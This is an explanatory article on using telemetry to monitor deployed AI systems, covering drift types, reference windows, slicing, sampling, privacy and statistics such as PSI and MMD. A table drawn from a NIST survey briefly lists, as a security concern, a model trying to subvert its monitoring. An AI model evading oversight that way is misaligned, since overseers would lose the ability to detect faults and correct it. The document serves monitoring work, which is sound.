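# Telemetry as a safety signal for deployed AI systems: confidence, drift, latency and retraining

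## What telemetry can show about a deployed AI system

Telemetry is data that software records automatically about a system's behaviour while people use it. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to an open-source toolkit for collecting such data, lists logs, metrics and traces as its forms. A log is a timestamped record of one event. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as requests per minute. A trace is the path of a single request through the components that handle it.

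Deployed AI systems produce a good deal of telemetry. The system may be a conventional predictive model, such as one that turns a loan application into a risk score. It may also be a hosted language model, which a provider runs on its own machines and customers reach over the internet, or an agent, which is a language model that works through several steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a booking system. In each case an operator can usually record the inputs, the outputs, how long the answer took and which version was running, and often how confident the model was. Most of the difficulty is in using these records to judge whether the system is still accurate and safe, which they don't show directly.

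### Direct measures and proxy signals

To measure a system's accuracy directly, an operator has to compare its outputs with ground truth, meaning the correct answers or real outcomes. A lender gets ground truth when a borrower repays or defaults, and a hospital gets it when a biopsy confirms or refutes what a model found in a scan. Ground truth often arrives months later, and sometimes it never arrives. The system's own decision can prevent it from arriving, because once a bank rejects an applicant, nobody will learn whether that person would have repaid.

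Operators can also count harm directly, through complaints, injuries and incident reports, but these counts miss errors that nobody notices or reports. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and sentinel events (hospitals' term for serious, unexpected harm to a patient) are unlikely to suffice on their own for generative AI in health. The paper also describes how direct measurement is made harder because the developer of a clinical product tracks its drift and stability, while the hospital sees what happens in the clinic. The telemetry and the outcome data may therefore be held by different organisations that cannot easily share them.

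Most telemetry consists of proxy signals, which are measurements used in place of the quantity of interest, such as confidence in place of accuracy. A proxy is usually available immediately and for every request, but using it assumes that it is correlated with its target, and that assumption can become false from one month to the next.

### The four signals

Confidence is a number a model attaches to its own output. For a model that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", it is the probability the model gives to the label it chose. For a language model, it usually comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer. A fall in confidence on some group of requests can be an early sign that the model is working on unfamiliar material. But models can also be highly confident on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and those are the inputs an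 operator would most want to be warned about.

Drift is a change in the data passing through a system. Operators look for it by comparing recent requests or answers with a reference window, the period or dataset that counts as normal. Several formulas can express the difference as a single number. Drift is visible only across many requests. The comparison does not require the correct answers, so it is useful when they arrive late, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the change did any damage.

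Latency is the time between a request and its response, or a specified part of it. It may rise because servers are overloaded, answers are longer, or an agent now takes twelve steps to do a job that used to take five. Latency is the easiest of the four signals to measure accurately, but the least directly related to whether an answer was right.

The record of updates is a dated list of what people changed: retraining (fitting the model again on newer data), a new model version, an edited prompt, or a different setting. It doesn't measure behaviour, but it helps explain the other three signals. If answers grew shorter on Tuesday afternoon and someone edited the system's instructions that morning, the edit is the obvious first cause to check. Such records have gaps, especially when a company rents a hosted model, because the provider can change the model without an entry appearing in the customer's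 log.

### Why behaviour changes after release

One cause is change in the world outside the system, such as rising prices, the spread of a new illness or a new law taking effect. A model learned its patterns from past data, so it doesn't adjust to these changes by itself.

Another cause is that someone changes the system. In medicine, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), this happens when developers update the model, its instructions or its tools, or when the templates of the patient records it reads change. The paper adds that if a second AI model is used as a judge to grade the first one's answers, the judge also changes when its developer updates it or somebody revises its marking scheme. Grades may then drop because the judge has become stricter, even though the system hasn't changed.

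Users also adapt. They learn which phrasing gets the answer they want and bring harder questions once the easy ones have gone well, and some stop checking the answers. The system's outputs can also alter its own inputs. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street will soon receive data about the traffic it caused there. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of research on monitoring, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) treat such feedback loops as something operators can judge only by a model's effects in the world, since the usual quality metrics do not cover them.

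Many language models give varying answers to the same request even when nothing has changed, so an operator has to separate real changes from ordinary variation.

### Input drift, output drift and concept drift

Suppose an online clothing shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. In November the questions shift from sizes to delivery dates because people are buying presents. This is input drift, a change in the distribution of the system's inputs. The right answer to any particular question hasn't changed since October, and whether customers suffer depends on how well the assistant handles questions about delivery.

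Output drift is a change in the distribution of what the system produces. For example, a clothing store's assistant that used to offer a refund in one conversation out of twenty might now offer one in one out of ten. The cause could be a faulty batch of coats, in which case the assistant is working correctly, or a careless edit to its instructions.

Concept drift is a change in which answer is correct for a given input. For example, if a shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen and nobody updates its AI assistant, the assistant will keep wrongly telling customers they have thirty days. Its inputs, outputs, confidence and latency all stay the same, and the update log is empty, so none of these signals shows the error.

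Much of the technical literature, including Leest and colleagues, calls input drift "feature drift" and output drift "prediction drift". Leest and colleagues note that both may be harmless, whereas concept drift usually makes a model less accurate and is hard to detect because the monitoring data does not include the correct answers. They also distinguish natural drift, which comes from changes in people or markets, from drift caused by faulty data handling.

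In their example, a model predicts which customers a website is about to lose. Page visits by younger users suddenly fall, which sets off a drift alarm. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or an unnoticed change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case an engineer has to repair the pipeline. The alarm is identical in all three cases, so the engineer needs information from outside the model to tell them apart, such as error logs from the data pipeline and the dates of marketing campaigns.

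### Failure without an error message

Ordinary software often fails in ways that other software can detect, such as crashing, returning an error code or running past a time limit. A model can fail without any of these signs. If a medical risk model receives a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, it may well do the same arithmetic in the same few milliseconds and return a score in the proper format. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, describe these as silent failures, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse.

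Even an operator who has ground truth can miss such failures by looking only at averages. If 2% of an assistant's requests come in Portuguese, and accuracy on those falls from 90% to 50%, accuracy over all requests falls by less than one percentage point. This is why operators measure a slice, meaning a subgroup of requests such as one language or one hospital, separately from the rest. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent's satisfactory final answer may also conceal needless loops, invalid tool calls, or an unsafe action taken along the way.

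### How monitoring stands in 2026

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. It draws on 87 papers that had appeared by June 2025 and on three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 participants. The survey gives the total as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the workshop notes and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

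| Category | What it covers | A concern from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How to tell that a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | How fast a model does a given task on given hardware |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How users' behaviour affects the frequency of unusual cases |
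| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Whether use stays within the model company's rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people downstream | Which side effects of use escape monitoring |

Drift and confidence fall mainly under functionality, and latency mainly under operations. The term "telemetry" itself appears among the gaps in human factors, where one participant wanted practitioners to think harder about what they can learn from telemetry about usage patterns. Another asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour that result from using the system.

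Rao and colleagues list interdependent obstacles to monitoring functionality. Drift is hard to detect, and participants asked how faster intervention by operators would affect drift monitoring. Each intervention also changes the system being monitored. Measuring drift requires a baseline, and participants doubted whether anyone had established one. They also wanted agreed thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. Setting a sensible threshold requires some knowledge of when deviations do harm, which in turn requires ground truth. One paper in the review describes correct labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Some failures also show up only over a long period, so detecting them takes more logging and a longer wait.

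All of this describes what practitioners say they find difficult. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring methods, and their June 2025 cutoff excludes more than a year of experience with agents.

Naveed and colleagues come closer to addressing how well existing methods work. They collected 94 sources on monitoring in live use, 37 academic and 57 from outside the usual academic channels, mostly preprints and the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 have no formal evaluation, 24 report one offline or in a controlled setting, and nine report one in live production. The choice of sources partly explains the figure of 45, since 42 of them come from outside academic publishing and product pages are unlikely to report controlled trials. Still, buyers have to rely on those pages for much of their information. One vendor reports that its product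 has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which is evidence of sales but not of how many failures the product caught. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

The review divides a deployed AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the servers, and the application in which people use the output. None of the 94 sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. Four is the most that a monitor for a conventional predictive model could cover, because such a model has no agent layer, but most sources cover far fewer. An engineer who can see only the model's outputs has little means of tracing a bad output back to corrupted data.

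The sources most often monitor operational performance (latency, errors, cost), input drift, safety and output drift. Only two monitor concept drift, the fewest for any property. Participants in the NIST workshops called this sort of pattern the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are easy to get. The review's inclusion criteria probably lower the count for concept drift, since they exclude methods that researchers had tested only on benchmarks. Many more sources track accuracy against real outcomes, which would detect the damage from concept drift even if nobody labelled it as such. But this requires outcome data, and 15 of the sources report that ground truth is late, missing or altered by actions people took in response to the model.

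## Choosing what to record and what counts as normal

Operators can only analyse what their software stored at the time. If it didn't save the prompt version with each answer in March, they can't group March's answers by prompt version in June. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a team should design its measurements before it builds the application, starting from the outcomes it wants and the safety limits it must stay within.

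### The record of one request

The table shows an invented record of a request to the clothing shop's assistant, in which a customer writing in Portuguese asks to return a coat and gets a refund. In the table, tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is, and the reasoning setting controls how much working the model does before it answers.

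| Field | Value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 Nov 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | Did behaviour change before or after some event? |
| Request and conversation IDs | r-88213, c-5107 | Which other records belong with this one? |
| Model requested | shop-model | Which model did the shop ask for? |
| Model that answered | shop-model-2026-10-30 | Has the provider put a new version behind the same name? |
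| Prompt version | returns-v14 | Which instructions was the model working from? |
| Sampling setting | temperature 0.3 | How much variation between answers is deliberate? |
| Reasoning setting | low | Did someone change how much working the model does? |
| Input summary | Portuguese, about a return | Are customers asking for something new? |
| Output summary | refund offered | Does the assistant do this more often than before? |
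| Token counts | 1,240 in; 310 out, 190 of them reasoning | Are requests or answers getting longer? |
| Confidence | mean log probability −0.22, or about 80% per token | On which requests was the model less sure of its wording? |
| Latency by stage | 4.1 s to first text, 1.1 s in order lookup, 4.6 s in all | Which stage was slow? |
| Refusal | no | Does the assistant turn away requests it should accept? |
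| Tool calls | look_up_order; issue_refund, £85 | What did the assistant do besides write? |
| Human override | none | Did a member of staff reverse the decision? |
| Later outcome | 26 Nov: refund wrong, coat bought 23 days before the request | Was the answer right? |

Only the last row shows the mistake. The assistant was still applying the old thirty-day return period instead of the new fourteen-day one. That row came from the accounts department's software nine days after the others, and the shop could match it to them only because both systems had stored the same request ID. Staff usually make overrides in a separate program, so those records need a shared ID too.

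The version fields matter most when two versions run side by side, as when a team tests a change on part of its traffic. For example, the assistant might normally offer a refund in 5% of conversations. If the shop sends a fifth of its customers to a new prompt with a 15% refund rate, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. An engineer who sees only the overall rate sees a modest rise that a bad batch of coats could explain. Timestamps don't help, because both prompts were in use at all hours. The version field lets the engineer calculate the rate for each prompt and see that the rise is confined to the new one.

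### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for fields, so that tools from different vendors can read the same record. Its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's site, that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

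OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from before the move, requires only the type of operation and the provider's name for every call to a model. The provider's name is a best guess, because many hosts offer their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The document also requires the name of the requested model if the software has it, and recommends recording the model that answered, the token counts and settings such as temperature.

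The gaps are mostly in fields that a safety reviewer would want. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's older list of fields, includes a prompt name but no prompt version, and a count of reasoning tokens but no reasoning setting. It has no dedicated field for log probabilities, refusals, safety filter verdicts, human overrides or later outcomes, though the new repository may have added some of these. It has a field for why a model stopped writing, but a refusal in ordinary prose will often have the same recorded reason as an answer. Operators can add their own fields, or put a refusal detector's verdict into the general fields for evaluation scores, but two companies' records may then not be comparable.

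Field names also change. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every release since v1.37, which renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep sending the old names until an operator opts in to the new ones. A company can therefore end up with both, and a chart that searches for only one will undercount without showing an error. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting the conventions to each new framework takes substantial time, and that the project's engineers have been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work under human review.

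For an agent, the unit of interest is the whole run. A trace represents a run as a set of spans, one for each piece of work, with a start and an end time. Each span carries the ID of the trace and the ID of the span that started it, which lets software rebuild the sequence. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe the result as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a diagram of steps whose arrows never loop back. The coat refund might look like this:

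- `invoke_agent`, the whole run: 4.6 s
  - `chat`, the model chooses to look up the order: 1.3 s
  - `execute_tool`, look_up_order: 1.1 s
  - `chat`, the model chooses to pay a refund: 0.9 s
  - `execute_tool`, issue_refund: 0.4 s
  - `chat`, the model writes to the customer: 0.9 s

The top span can also hold the agent's version and the conversation ID, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. But a tool's arguments and results are opt-in, so a trace with the default settings would show that the assistant called the refund tool, but not that it paid £85 or who received it. Some steps may be missing altogether, because, as Wang points out, no span appears unless the framework or added software emits it. Where a company's own code runs a tool, its developers may have to add the span by hand, so a trace without a payment span is weak evidence that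 no payment took place.

### Choosing a reference window

With the records in place, the operator has to decide which of them count as normal. All the usual candidates have drawbacks.

The training data are an obvious baseline for a conventional model, since the model learned its patterns from them, but teams often rebalance these data on purpose. A fraud model may learn from a dataset in which half the payments are fraudulent, when the real share is one in a thousand. Comparing that dataset with live payments would raise an alarm on the first day. Training and live data may also differ because separate software prepared them, a fault that Naveed and colleagues list as "training-serving skew". Customers of a hosted language model usually can't use this baseline because they don't have the training data.

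A validation set consists of examples that developers held back from training to test the model. It comes with correct answers, so the operator knows how accurate the model was on it. But it is usually small, and it may leave out some groups of customers, such as Portuguese ones.

The first weeks of live use avoid that problem, but they include launch bugs and curious early users. Someone also has to check a sample of the answers from those weeks. If the assistant was wrongly refusing refunds at launch and nobody noticed, the fault becomes part of the reference, and the alarm goes off when an engineer fixes it.

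All three windows are fixed. The alternative is a sliding window, such as the previous four weeks, which moves forward with time. It adapts to gradual change automatically, which is also its weakness. Suppose the share of conversations that end in a refund is 5.2% in week 1 and rises by 0.2 percentage points every week. The shop wants an alarm whenever the current week differs from the reference by more than 2 percentage points.

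| Week | Refund rate | Difference from weeks 1–4 (fixed) | Difference from previous four weeks (sliding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 7.6% | 2.1, alarm | 0.5 |
| 26 | 10.2% | 4.7, alarm | 0.5 |
| 52 | 15.4% | 9.9, alarm | 0.5 |

By the end of the year the refund rate has almost tripled, and the sliding comparison has never moved off half a point.

Suppose a shop has no long-term drift, and its rate is 5.5% all year except for six weeks after Christmas, when people return presents and it rises to 9.5%. A fixed window taken from an ordinary month raises an alarm in all six weeks, every year, and staff learn to ignore it. The sliding window does somewhat better. It raises an alarm in each of the first two weeks, until its baseline reflects the higher rate, and then two more when the rate returns to its normal 5.5%.

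Comparing each week with the same week of the previous year accounts for most seasonal effects, but it requires a year of data, and movable holidays such as Easter still cause problems. Comparing against both a fixed and a sliding window is usually worthwhile, because a sudden fault should show up in both comparisons and a slow one only in the fixed comparison. When the team decides that a change is legitimate, it can move the fixed window and should record the date and reason.

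Some limits don't need a reference window. If the shop's policy requires a person to approve any refund above £200, an unapproved £300 refund is a violation, however common such refunds were last month.

### Slices

Whatever the window, an operator also needs to make the comparison within slices of the data, such as language, hospital, device type, model version or kind of request. Sensible slices follow the ways the system could plausibly fail some people and not others. Each slice needs its own reference, since Portuguese-speaking customers, for example, may always have asked for more refunds than other customers.

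Rates are noisier in smaller slices. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a week, 200 of them in Portuguese, and the true refund rate is a steady 5% in both groups. Over all conversations, chance moves the weekly rate by less than half a point in most weeks. The Portuguese slice averages ten refunds a week, but six or fourteen would not be unusual, so the 2-point alarm would go off about one week in seven with nothing wrong. Dividing the data by ten languages, five topics and three prompt versions would make the problem worse, because the 150 slices would average only 67 conversations each. An operator can widen the threshold for small slices or collect several weeks of data before comparing, but both delay the discovery of a real fault.

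Slicing by an attribute also requires recording it first. A shop that wants to know whether its assistant treats older customers worse has to store something about their age, which it might prefer not to keep.

### Sampling, retention and privacy

Full records are large, especially for agents. Snowflake says that teams control the cost by sampling or dropping telemetry, then find gaps when they need the data most. Snowflake sells storage for these records, so it has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports the claim for rare events. If two of every 10,000 weekly requests lead to a dangerous tool call and the operator keeps a random 1% of 10,000 requests a week, the sample will include such a call about once a year.

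OpenTelemetry advises software to supply a few fields, such as the operation and the requested model, when a span starts, because the decision to keep the span may depend on them. A decision made that early can't reflect how the request ends. The operator can instead wait until the request is over and keep every error, refusal and payment along with 1% of everything else, but then has to store the sampling rate with each record. If 3% of 10,000 requests end in refusal and the operator keeps all 300 of those plus 97 of the others, refusals make up 76% of the stored records, and anyone who forgets to weight them by sampling rate will think the assistant refuses most requests.

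How long to keep the records depends partly on when ground truth arrives. A lender that deletes its logs after 90 days can't connect them to a default in the eleventh month. Some laws also set minimum retention periods.

The longer an operator keeps the full text, the more data can leak. Customers type in addresses, illnesses and complaints about their employers, and an agent's tool results may contain entire account records. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore specify that software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. They describe two ways of opting in. An operator can write the text into the trace, which suits testing before release, or store it separately and leave only a reference in the trace. They recommend separate storage for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, because an engineer investigating slow responses then doesn't need permission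 to read customers' messages.

Storing only summaries exposes much less information. Weekly counts by language and topic are enough to detect many kinds of drift, but an operator can't use them to answer a question that nobody anticipated when the counts were made. For example, if a regulator asks whether the assistant ever gave advice about fabric allergies, the operator can't tell from a table that has no row for that topic.

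Hashing replaces a text with a short code computed from it. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Hashes can therefore show whether a stored record has changed. Traccia, a product described by Naik and colleagues (most of whom work for its maker), uses them this way in evidence for auditors. Hashes can't measure drift in meaning, because "Can I return this?" and "Can I send this back?" get unrelated codes. They also protect short, predictable data poorly. A century has only about 36,500 dates of birth, so anyone with a list of birthdays hashed without a secret key can hash every date and look for matches. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

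Those protections make it harder to join logs from different organisations, which is already difficult. The shop has the conversation, the model's provider has the details of how its servers handled it, and a payment company has the record of the refund. Their formats and clocks may differ, and if each hashes the customer's name with its own key, the codes won't match. Sampling also leaves fewer records to join. If the shop and the provider each independently keep a random 10% of requests, only 1% of requests will appear in both logs.

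The remedy is a trace ID that travels with the request. Wang describes how OpenTelemetry's conventions now pass this ID across calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Providers are also starting to release more of their own telemetry. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools.

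A joined record may still have to be credible to someone who trusts none of the companies involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a specification for this purpose. It uses the processor's security features to produce a tamper-resistant record of the software an agent ran, the policies in force and the tools it used. The format is meant to be portable between cloud providers. Such a record could establish that the shop's assistant called the refund tool under a given policy, but the accounts department would still have to check whether the customer was owed the money.

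## Measuring drift in inputs and outputs

After choosing a reference window, an operator measures how much recent records differ from it. The simplest formulas handle one quantity at a time, either an input, such as an applicant's income, or an output, such as a model's score.

### The population stability index

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. A lender divides the reference applicants into bins, such as income bands, then works out what share of the reference applicants and of the recent applicants falls into each one. If pᵢ is the reference share of bin i and qᵢ is the recent share, then

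PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all bins. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

Suppose the lender drew four income bands so that each held 25% of last year's applicants. This year the bands hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Income band | Last year | This year | Difference | ln(this year / last year) | Product |
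|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.228 |

The highest band contributes almost twice as much as the lowest, although both moved by 15 points, because the logarithm depends on the ratio. The highest band shrank by a factor of 2.5, while the lowest grew by a factor of 1.6.

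PSI depends on where the lender draws the bands. If the highest band starts at £60,000 and everyone in it doubles their income, PSI doesn't change. PSI also barely changes when a rare event becomes more common. If the clothing shop's assistant goes from offering a refund in 5% of conversations to 10%, PSI is only 0.037. If an agent's dangerous tool calls rise tenfold, from 0.02% of requests to 0.2%, PSI is 0.004. Operators should track the rate of rare, serious events directly.

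PSI can't be calculated directly when a bin is empty, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Suppose the highest income band empties and the other three hold a third of applicants each. Software that skips the empty bin gives a PSI of 0.07, while software that replaces the zero with 0.01% gives 2.03. An operator comparing figures from two tools needs to know how each one handles empty bins.

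### Three other distances

Jensen–Shannon divergence also works on bins, but it compares each window with the average of the two. If mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, the divergence is half the sum over all bins of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where an empty bin's own term counts as zero. A bin can therefore be empty in one window without causing problems, and the result never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, show that with no drift the divergence is about one eighth as large as PSI, so a team that switches from PSI and keeps its old threshold will miss most of the drift it used to detect.

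The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of records at or below x. The test statistic is the widest gap between the two windows:

D = max over all x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

In the income example, the two lower bands held 50% of applicants last year and hold 70% now, so D is at least 0.20. The test suits quantities with a natural order, such as income or answer length, and it gives the value at which the gap is widest. It barely registers changes at the extremes. If one refund in a thousand rises from £50 to £50,000, D is only 0.001.

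Wasserstein distance is the average distance that records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the refund example it is about £50, as large as the typical refund, so this measure does detect the change. But a single typing error of the same size would have the same effect. The distance is also in the units of the data, so no single threshold works for all variables, and comparing drift in income with drift in age requires rescaling both.

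Only some of these measures depend on the order of the bins. The table shows all four measures for the income example and for a version with the same four percentages in different bands. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is calculated at the band edges, and the unit of Wasserstein distance is one band.

| Measure | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40, 10, 30, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.028 | 0.028 |
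| Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Applicants in the first version are clearly poorer than last year's. In the second version, the changes partly offset each other, and only the last two measures reflect that.

### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 rules come from

Many teams do nothing when the population stability index (PSI) is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule of thumb to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave the two cut-offs in an example without tying them to a particular size of change or to the number of cases. Yurdakul's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), noted that the cut-offs were still in use without reference to how often they raise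 false alarms or miss real shifts.

Those error rates depend on sample size, because random samples from the same population differ by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu credit Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, the thesis's first adviser, with working out how large these differences tend to be. When there is no drift, PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, scaled by (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two windows. A chi-squared variable's average equals its degrees of freedom, so with ten bins and 100 cases per window, PSI averages about 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18 without any drift.

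A lender with windows of that size would see PSI above 0.1 in about 83% of comparisons and above 0.25 in about 19%, even if its applicants never changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples with 500 cases each, and got an average of 0.0183, compared with the 0.0180 the formula gives.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes sample size into account, so with large samples it can flag differences too small to matter. At the usual 5% significance level, it flags any gap between the two cumulative distributions larger than about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two windows. With a million cases per window, that threshold is 0.0019.

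| Cases per window | Average PSI with no drift, ten bins | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Smallest gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 | 0.0019 |

For an assistant with a million conversations a week, the test would raise an alarm if the share of questions under 50 words moved from 60.0% to 60.2%. The change would probably be real, but few people would think it needed an urgent response. For PSI with ten bins, the 0.1 rule has a 5% false alarm rate only at about 340 cases per window.

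Potgieter and colleagues simulated the 0.25 rule a million times for each of several sample sizes. They treated the reference shares as known exactly, which halves the average PSI compared with two windows of equal size. With ten bins, 50 cases and no shift, the rule still triggered a rebuild of the model 24% of the time. With a moderate shift, whose true PSI was 0.1, it triggered a rebuild in 55% of runs with 50 cases, 25% with 100, 4% with 200 and almost none with 500. Taking no action at 500 cases is defensible because a true PSI of 0.1 is below the threshold, but it is hard to defend a rule under which the same shift leads to a rebuild at a small bank and no action at a large one. Small samples are common in practice, and the paper cites South African banks with portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

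Their alternative tests whether any bin has moved by more than a tolerance the bank sets in advance, which is better than testing whether anything has changed at all. But the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases in 20 equal bins, it is about 0.15 percentage points per bin, so a large bank that adopts the recommended tolerance will still react to very small changes.

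Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend relying on the chi-squared formula only when the smaller window has at least 400 cases and every bin has at least five expected cases. In their simulations with 200 cases per window, Jensen–Shannon divergence gave fewer false alarms than PSI but also caught fewer real shifts (27% versus 32%).

All these formulas assume that cases are independent, but in live traffic they often aren't. If each customer's software sends the same request 20 times, 10,000 requests carry about as much information as 500 independent ones. The average PSI with no drift is then about 0.036 instead of 0.0018. An operator can measure how much PSI varies in ordinary use by computing it between pairs of past weeks in which nothing went wrong.

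With very large samples, the size of a change is more useful than its statistical significance. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, suggest measuring how much the two distributions overlap. In the income example, the overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each band, 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%. This means a fifth of applicants would have to be in a different band for the two years to match, which a manager can understand without training in statistics. Engineers often write their own rules in similarly plain terms. Leest and colleagues give the example of an alert when the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent.

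### Comparing many measurements at once

Checking one quantity at a time misses changes in how quantities combine. Suppose a lender's applicants have the same distributions of income and requested loan size as last year, but now the low earners want the large loans. PSI is zero for both income and loan size, although the applications have become much riskier. Averages of the model's output can also hide drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that a change in one attribute may raise predicted risk while a change in another lowers it, leaving the average unchanged.

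Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It requires a kernel, a function that gives a pair of records a similarity score, typically 1 for identical records and close to 0 for distant ones. The calculation is

MMD² = average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of old–new pairs

If both windows come from the same population, an old record is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. Software checks whether a result is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculating. With a suitable kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but it loses sensitivity when records contain many numbers. It is also slow on large windows, because two windows of 10,000 records each contain about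 200 million pairs. The result is a single number, so it doesn't show what changed.

A classifier trained to tell old data from new is easier to interpret. The operator splits each window in half, trains a model on the first halves to predict which window a record came from, and tests it on the second halves. If the windows are alike, the model should be right about half the time. On 500 test records, half of them old, an accuracy above about 54% is evidence of drift. The operator can then read the records that the classifier most confidently labelled as new, which may well show what has changed. The operator has to remove timestamps, order numbers and software versions before training, since any of them would let the classifier separate the windows perfectly without revealing useful information about drift. Sample size matters here too, because on a million test records an accuracy of 50.1%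 is already statistically significant.

### Text and images

Text and images have no natural bins, so operators usually use a neural network to convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. Developers train these networks to give similar embeddings to items with similar meaning or appearance. The embeddings of "Can I return this?" and "Can I send this back?" should therefore be close together, even though the hashes of the two sentences are unrelated.

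With embeddings for both windows, the operator can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension separately, or compare whole embeddings using MMD or a classifier. The operator can also group the reference embeddings into perhaps 20 clusters, assign each new question to the nearest one, and compute PSI on the clusters' shares. Someone can then read a few questions from each cluster and give it a name such as "late parcels", which makes alarms easier to understand. Questions on a completely new topic are also assigned to the nearest cluster, so tracking how far questions lie from their cluster's centre helps to detect them. Comparing the average embedding of each window takes the least compute, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

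Embeddings also lose detail. Requests for refunds of £85 and £850 may get almost the same embedding, and so may an instruction and its negation.

The numbers can only be compared with others from the same embedding model. If the shop switches models, or a provider updates one without changing its name, the same questions will produce different numbers. If the new lists differ in length from the old ones, the software will probably crash, which at least exposes the problem. Otherwise, the comparison runs normally and shows large drift even though the text hasn't changed.

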